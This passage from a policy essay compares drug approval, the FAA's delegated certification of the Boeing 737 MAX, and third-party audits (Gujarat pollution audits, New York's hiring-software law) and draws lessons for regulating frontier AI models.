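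Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) reports that Makary and Prasad made the change in a two-page journal article, without formal guidance or rulemaking, and that both had left the agency by June. The headline of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* suggests that the new default may not last. Developers and investors can't plan around a standard that changes this easily, and the public can't rely on it much either.

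### What approval misses

Trials are too small to find every danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people taking the drug has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Doctors also have trouble noticing when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, because they expect to see that illness anyway.

The painkiller Vioxx did the second kind of harm. The FDA approved it in 1999. The following year a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, run by its maker, Merck, found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA had no power to order a new warning, and negotiated with Merck over the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found 46 heart attacks, strokes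 and similar events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group.

About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, so a difference of 20 patients in one trial implied a very large number nationwide. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from the risks found in trials to everyone who took the drug, so the estimate is uncertain, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the toll of the sulfanilamide disaster.

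Liability doesn't seem to have made up for the failure. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, which is about $35,000 to $55,000 for each case of heart disease in Graham's estimate. Few patients could prove that Vioxx, rather than age or smoking, had caused their heart attack. In Shavell's model, liability deters too little in such situations. Also in 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and new warnings after approval.

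The FDA also approves some drugs knowing that important evidence is missing. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement expected to predict the benefit to patients. For example, the company may show that a drug shrinks tumours instead of showing that patients live longer. It must then confirm the benefit in a further study while it sells the drug.

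A drug can stay on sale for years after a trial fails to confirm its benefit. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and a larger trial reported no benefit in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but it stayed on the market until April 2023. Promises made at approval are also hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming study be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

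The same weakness would affect approval of AI models. A laboratory test for dangerous abilities is a kind of surrogate endpoint. Researchers know much less about how well such tests predict harm than oncologists know about how well tumour measurements predict patient outcomes. If a government approved a model on condition that the developer finish the safety work later, the drug record suggests that much of the work would be late or never done.

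### What approval costs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. The actual number fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, well below his prediction. He also found little sign that the law had kept out ineffective drugs, judging whether drugs worked largely by whether doctors and patients kept buying them. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

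Critics doubt that the law caused all of the fall in new drug introductions. Introductions had begun to decline before 1962, and thalidomide probably made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American rules roughly halved it. But Britain also tightened its controls in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

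Counting new drugs also treats a minor variation on an old medicine the same as a breakthrough. Peltzman's measure of benefits assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, and the FDA's review of older products is strong evidence that they often can't. Peltzman was probably right that the law deprived patients of some useful drugs, but the study is much less convincing when it claims that they got little in return.

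Most of the expense comes from the trials that companies must run before they apply, and comparatively little comes from the FDA's own decision. Some of the delay comes from companies doing more than the rules require. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only the manufacturing data they need before they first test a drug on people. Firms that fear refusal tend to produce too much evidence, and AI developers would have the same incentive if a regulator didn't specify what evidence it required.

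Regulators have their own bias, toward caution. An official who approves a harmful drug such as Vioxx may have to explain the decision to the Senate, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good drug. Such caution makes most sense when a mistaken approval would do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. Supporters of requiring approval for AI believe this is true of frontier models, but opponents disagree.

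### Where the fit with frontier AI is weak

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation more narrowly than most people who call for an "FDA for AI". In their definition, the regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. They examine the conditions that make this work for medicines and find that frontier AI meets them poorly in several respects:

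- **The product.** A drug is a particular molecule. A developer or customer can change a model with more training or by connecting it to other software, and it's unclear how much change makes a new product that needs approval.
- **The harms.** Drug regulators know many of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. For frontier AI there is no agreed list of harms, let alone probabilities. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, as banking regulators did before 2008 when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices.
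- **Visibility.** Hospitals, review boards and the FDA all know about a drug trial. An AI company can train and test a model privately. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.
- **Danger before approval.** A failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal a failed model and use it.
- **Borders.** Developers can move to countries with weaker rules, and the harm may spread back.

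The most serious of these problems is the poor understanding of harms, which is hard to fix by law. A regulator can demand a large drug trial to check for liver damage because it knows what to count, but it can't specify a trial for an AI ability that nobody has identified. The other problems are much easier to fix. Governments could find most frontier developers by their data centres, as Carpenter and Ezell recognise. A regulator could define a product by setting thresholds for what counts as a major change, though companies would argue about them.

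Carpenter and Ezell explain why required tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other, though they take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines or a necessary part of regulating AI. A company that needs a regulator's permission has a reason to run the tests the regulator wants and to run them well. It will also need permission for its next product, so misleading the regulator is risky even when the current product is profitable. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, who release new models more often than drug companies release new drugs.

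Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs, major modifications and operating big data centres should need approval, since a model can be dangerous before release. They think lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, together with better tests, could provide lessons for an approval regime if governments later want one. Medicines regulation took a similar path, from inspection in 1906 to full approval in 1962. But that path relied on disasters that society could survive and learn from, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might not allow that. This is probably the main weakness of a gradual approach.

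The AI Now Institute, by contrast, finds that FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models underneath them. A regulator can test whether software that reads X-rays finds tumours, but can't list every use of a general-purpose model. For general models, the institute would at least require clear documentation, including of the training data, and it looks to financial regulation for ways to handle risks that spread through a whole system.

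Requiring approval for applications is sensible for medical or hiring software, but it misses the cases that most worry supporters of upstream constraints. Nobody will apply for approval to sell an application that helps people build weapons, and a general model with that ability is dangerous before anyone builds an application on it. Approval therefore works best for applications, where the catastrophic risk is smallest.

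Two of the report's other findings apply better to AI. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should ask for evidence of benefits as well as safety, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. The FDA, for example, accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. The report also credits the FDA with making companies produce new knowledge about medicines, which an approval process can do even if the agency never refuses an application.

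### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA had authorised 692 AI-enabled medical devices by October 2023. At first it accepted only "locked" software, whose behaviour does not change with use. Under the traditional rules, a maker would often have needed a new review to retrain such software on new data.

The agency's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it set out in draft guidance in 2023 and final guidance in 2024. A company describes in its original application the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For instance, a maker of scan-reading software might get advance permission to retrain the software for a new type of scanner, provided its accuracy stays above a set level. Changes outside the plan may need a new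 application.

This solves part of the product problem that Carpenter and Ezell describe, because the approval covers a range of versions. It would suit routine updates to a frontier model but would do little for a new generation of models, because a developer can't describe in advance the effects of abilities it doesn't know the model will have.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, thinks that for adaptive software the FDA should put more effort into monitoring after sale and less into approval. Even with an ordinary drug, doctors learn a lot once a larger and more varied population takes it. Evidence from before sale goes out of date faster when software keeps changing. While regulators are still working out what to require, Sharkey would rely on product liability, under which people can sue over defective products. Lawsuits would reveal information about risks that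 regulators could use to write better rules.

For this to work, approval must not shield companies from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that most state-law claims cannot proceed against makers of high-risk devices that passed the FDA's full review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average. Makers of devices that go through the lighter process, which takes about 20 hours, get no such protection. Sharkey proposes letting a lawsuit proceed if it presents evidence of a risk that the FDA has not considered. That would give companies a reason to report new dangers promptly.

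Sharkey's case is strong for software that harms patients one at a time, since early injuries can prompt a correction before many more occur. Vioxx shows how slow that correction can be when nobody can tell which patients the product has harmed. The argument is also weak where a single failure could be catastrophic. Still, Sharkey does not want regulators simply to wait. The FDA took years to decide that home genetic tests needed its approval, and meanwhile the testing company 23andMe built a large private database that gave it an advantage over later competitors.

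A regulator could also move from advance approval to later review on a fixed schedule. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician might have to approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after they were issued, and then check only a weekly sample.

Checks on this scale would provide limited evidence. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 without an error it could be about 0.6%. Such rates are probably acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them. But for a drug that can kill, 0.6% would mean six dangerous prescriptions in every thousand, and a weekly sample would miss most of them.

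## Aircraft: certification shared with the manufacturer

In the United States, a new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. This is approval regulation, as with medicines. But unlike the FDA, the FAA lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the judgments on its behalf.

### How an aircraft type is certified

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for any feature that existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer drafts plans that state which test, analysis or simulation will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA decides whether those methods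 are sound.

The manufacturer runs the main ground and flight tests only after this. The FAA inspects prototypes, oversees the flights, and issues the type certificate once it is satisfied that the design complies. After the FAA has audited the manufacturer's quality system, a production certificate lets the company build copies. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

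Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA collects safety data from airlines and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to repair the aircraft or change how crews fly it. In an emergency, it can ground every aircraft of that type.

### Why the FAA delegates

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. The manufacturer pays them, but when they approve a test plan or a safety analysis, they are supposed to decide as the FAA would.

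The FAA shares certification with manufacturers partly because it has too few staff to do it alone. Its certification service has a little over 1,300 people to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The other reason is that the engineers who design a flight computer understand it better than any outside inspector. Delegation can widen this knowledge gap, because a regulator that rarely does the detailed work has trouble keeping people who can do it. An international panel found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

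### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The agency concentrates on what has changed in a variant, and Boeing had a strong reason to make the changes look small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the discount would have totaled at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest used the full option. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

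The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In a few unusual situations, such as near a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, when the aircraft had a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high G-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

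In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at those speeds too. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the old one, and relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after executives approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

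The FAA's flight-test staff did know that MCAS now had a wider range, but the FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had passed this on, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the expansion many times, but it never updated the certification plans to describe it. Boeing employees had also agreed in 2013 to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA approved this plan.

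By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but later handed over both. In January 2017 it rejected one of them because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March.

Boeing's delegated employees could have warned the FAA about MCAS. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four delegated employees knew about this test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share the result. In 2015 another delegated employee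 asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, as later happened. When Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure.

Delegation doesn't fully explain the failure, since the FAA staff who knew about the wider range also missed the danger. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes a basic weakness in that process, which is that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to say which changes are significant. The FAA wrote 88 papers on issues with the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), American and foreign experts concluded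 that FAA staff would probably have required such a paper if they had fully understood the system, and that it would probably have exposed the danger. Even a fully independent inspector would have had trouble if Boeing decided what deserved inspection.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the remedy. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

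Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared their first analysis with the FAA on 4 November. Three days later the agency issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond. Within a week, the recorder's data had revealed a danger that five years of certification had missed. But the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, even though it estimated in December that an uncorrected fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

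China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA followed later that day, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the two crashes. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before the FAA approved it, but once it was flying, the FAA in effect wanted evidence that it was dangerous before grounding it. Foreign regulators thought two crashes of a new type within five months were reason enough. No one died because of the FAA's two-day delay, but its decision not to ground the MAX after the first crash was disastrous.

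The grounding lasted 20 months. This time the FAA itself made every finding about the redesigned MCAS, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Airlines had to install the changes, test the sensors on every aircraft and give their pilots special training before flying passengers again.

| | MCAS as certified in 2017 | MCAS as approved in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | One | Two; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
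| Repetition | Can act again five seconds after the pilot's correction | Acts once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Strength | Repeated movements can overpower the pilot | Stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column |
| Pilots' information | The manual leaves MCAS out | New procedures and compulsory training |

Doing the work in-house did not fully protect the FAA from Boeing's influence. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

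The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, at least fifty times what the Southwest clause was worth. In Shavell's model of liability, a company with so much to lose should have taken a precaution as cheap as using the second sensor, which was already on the aircraft. Boeing didn't, apparently because its engineers underestimated the risk. When one engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it wasn't. A regulator can correct such a mistake only if it makes its own estimate of the risk, but the FAA had largely adopted Boeing's.

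### What Boeing may approve today

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed the system in ways that quite directly address what went wrong with MCAS. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve the people who serve in delegated units. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour on which the feature relies. Congress also told the FAA to start requiring anyone who wants to modify an approved airliner to outline the system changes at the beginning.

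Congress was less firm about another provision, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 has no such system, and the FAA had excused the MAX from installing one partly because of the expense. When two more MAX variants were about to miss the deadline, Congress lifted it in exchange for other safety features. The FAA certified the larger variant, the 737-10, in October 2026 after years of delay (Holloway 2026: *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

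Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which the FAA withdrew for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA found comparable production quality whoever did the checking. In July 2026 the FAA therefore let Boeing certify all new aircraft of both types, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

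The comparison was a sensible test, although Boeing's inspectors presumably knew about it. But it checked whether aircraft matched their approved design, and the danger of MCAS was in the design. It is more relevant to another failure, Boeing's delivery of about 200 MAX aircraft with a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work, although the approved design included a working one. The company discovered the fault in August 2017, and a delegated employee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

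Boeing's employees still approve parts of its designs for the FAA, which in 2025 renewed that authority for three years. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

The FAA has also limited how fast Boeing can build planes. It capped MAX production at 38 a month after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in January 2024. It raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and has since backed an increase to 47. A regulator can evidently limit a company's pace, though the FAA did so only after an accident.

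### Learning from accidents and near misses

Certification accounts for only part of aviation's safety record. Under international rules, countries investigate air accidents solely to prevent more of them, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It cannot order changes, but its recommendations often become binding when the FAA adopts them.

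Investigators also learn from flights that nearly crashed. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports.

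Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

Many people credit investigation and reporting with much of this improvement, but nobody can neatly separate their contribution from that of better engines, navigation and training. Some of the better equipment resulted from accidents. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Investigators found many dangers that the rules would otherwise have missed, but many of their lessons would have remained advice without certification and other binding rules.

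Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then looked at data from roughly the previous three years and found 85 especially close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

### What carries over to AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA. The most obvious obstacle is that aviation's standards took decades of accidents to develop. The FAA writes special conditions for the few features of an aircraft that its rules don't cover, but an AI regulator would have to write them for almost every feature of a frontier model. The regulator could still borrow the certification plan. If it agreed with a developer before testing which results would be acceptable, the developer would find it harder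 to explain away a bad one.

Frequent new versions would also make AI harder to certify. The MAX took about five years to certify, and the FAA still missed a change to its MCAS software. AI developers release new models within months of each other and modify them in between, so, like Boeing, they would want a regulator to review only the changes. To avoid repeating the MCAS mistake, the regulator would have to decide for itself which changes matter, or require developers to repeat the main tests after any substantial training.

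A new AI regulator would probably be even shorter of staff and expertise than the FAA, so it would be tempted to delegate. The MAX case suggests that it could leave routine checks to developers but should itself check anything new or potentially catastrophic. Hiring outside firms would not fully solve the problem if developers paid them, because the firms would have the same conflict of interest found in other kinds of audit.

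AI failures can also be much harder to detect than crashes. An airliner's disappearance is public within hours, and investigators can recover its recorders. If a model helps someone break into a company's network, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the developer may hold the only detailed record. Investigators would need developers to keep logs and hand them over, much as airliners must carry flight recorders.

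A reporting system for near misses looks like the easiest part of aviation to copy, because it can start before anyone has agreed on safety standards. But it would need limits on immunity. Aviation's system protects the individual who admits a mistake, while families can still sue the airline. If an AI law gave the same protection to companies, a developer could escape a penalty for a dangerous decision by reporting it promptly.

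## Independent audits: factories in Gujarat, hiring software in New York, AI companies

Boeing's delegated inspectors were employees of the company they inspected. Outside auditors aren't, but in most industries the company they audit chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

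### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a certified auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Because the court anticipated conflicts of interest, an audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams must renew their certificates every two years, and it can lose its certification for filing false reports.

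Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished because the regulator wasn't following up.

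The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
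- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors didn't know that anyone might check. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were above it.

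Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to fear an honest audit. If the regulator had usually ignored violations, the same reform might well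 have made the reports accurate without reducing pollution.

Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment couldn't measure their separate effects. The changes probably depend on one another. With a higher flat fee but no repeat readings, for instance, an auditor could keep the money and invent the numbers. The reform also didn't eliminate cheating. For airborne particles, 39% of the new audit readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. In each of the two years, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit.

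Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. But the reform was cheap, adding about 21,000 rupees ($420) per plant each year in higher fees, plus the cost of the repeat readings. The old system already had rotation of auditors, certification and penalties for lying, the kind of safeguards reformers usually propose first, but they weren't enough while the factory chose and paid the auditor.

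### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to use audits to reduce discrimination in hiring. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores job applicants, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

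The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is each group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies with it by posting the number, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and that employers would then buy fairer ones.

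This requires applicants to find the audits. In late 2023, for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

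It is impossible to say how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions such as a human decision. Two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

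An employer that gets a bad result has good reason to hide it, because anyone who wants to sue can use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence. The maximum fine of $1,500 per day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. A New York employer can withhold a truthful report with much the same effect as the false reports that auditors in Gujarat wrote to hide violations under the old rules.

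For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all companies of that size use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could see whether the tool had improved.

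Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Now suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, but all were women and 25 of them advanced. The true rate for women is then 35%, and the ratio is 0.7. This example is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often turn an apparent pass into a failure.

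A determined regulator could have dealt with some of this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account by the law firm DLA Piper. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools.

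Local Law 144 is formally an ex ante rule, since an employer must have the tool audited before using it. But the employer may use the tool whatever the audit finds. The rule can therefore stop only employers who skip the audit, and the city seldom looked for them. One employer did tell Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and null compliance makes it very hard to find out.

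### Whether audits distract from stronger rules

The AI Now Institute had already argued, in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, that governments were relying too much on audits. It notes that there is no agreement on which harms an auditor of algorithms should look for or how to measure them. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large online platforms to get audits covering "systemic risks", a term so broad that auditors can focus on the risks least awkward for their clients. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for a simple template.

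The institute also objects that if the law gives outside researchers access to company data and expects them to find the problems, the burden of proof falls on people with far less money and staff than the company. The company may decide who counts as a researcher, or use trade secrecy to block publication. The large technology firms publish their own auditing tools and support voluntary frameworks, which the institute sees as a way to head off firm prohibitions.

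The evidence from Gujarat and New York supports the complaint about standards. Auditors in Gujarat checked whether a plant's particle emissions exceeded a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. New York requires audits of hiring software to report a number but sets no limit for it. The AI Now Institute itself is more favourable to inspections in which a regulator investigates whether a company has broken a specific rule, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms of Trivago, a travel website. The Gujarat reform made private audits more like these inspections.

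The claim that audits crowd out stronger rules is harder to support, because it requires evidence that legislators would have passed a prohibition if audits had not been available. Industry's enthusiasm for audits isn't proof of that. In Gujarat, audits were added to existing pollution limits and penalties, and better audits made those limits more effective. Companies probably prefer an audit to a ban, but some also prefer an audit to no rule at all, because customers and insurers want reassurance.

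*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write the missing standards and revise them continuously. Manheim and colleagues partly agree with the AI Now Institute. They think the current rush to write audit standards is actively harmful, because it produces many inconsistent documents that are soon obsolete. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed most of what the product could do. They would also have auditors examine how a company collects data, trains models and makes decisions, as well as the finished model.

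Auditing the process makes sense for frontier AI because some of the danger arises before a model is finished. A board would also help with the pacing problem, but it would still face the more basic problem of not knowing what harm a new AI ability could do. Gujarat's regulator could set a limit for particles because scientists had studied what particles do to lungs, and a board has no equivalent research on a new AI ability. A board that only writes standards would also leave the auditor dependent on the client, which was the main reason for false reports in Gujarat.

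### What an auditor of frontier AI needs to see

Audits of frontier AI companies are at an earlier stage than audits of factories in Gujarat or hiring software in New York. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can trust an audit.

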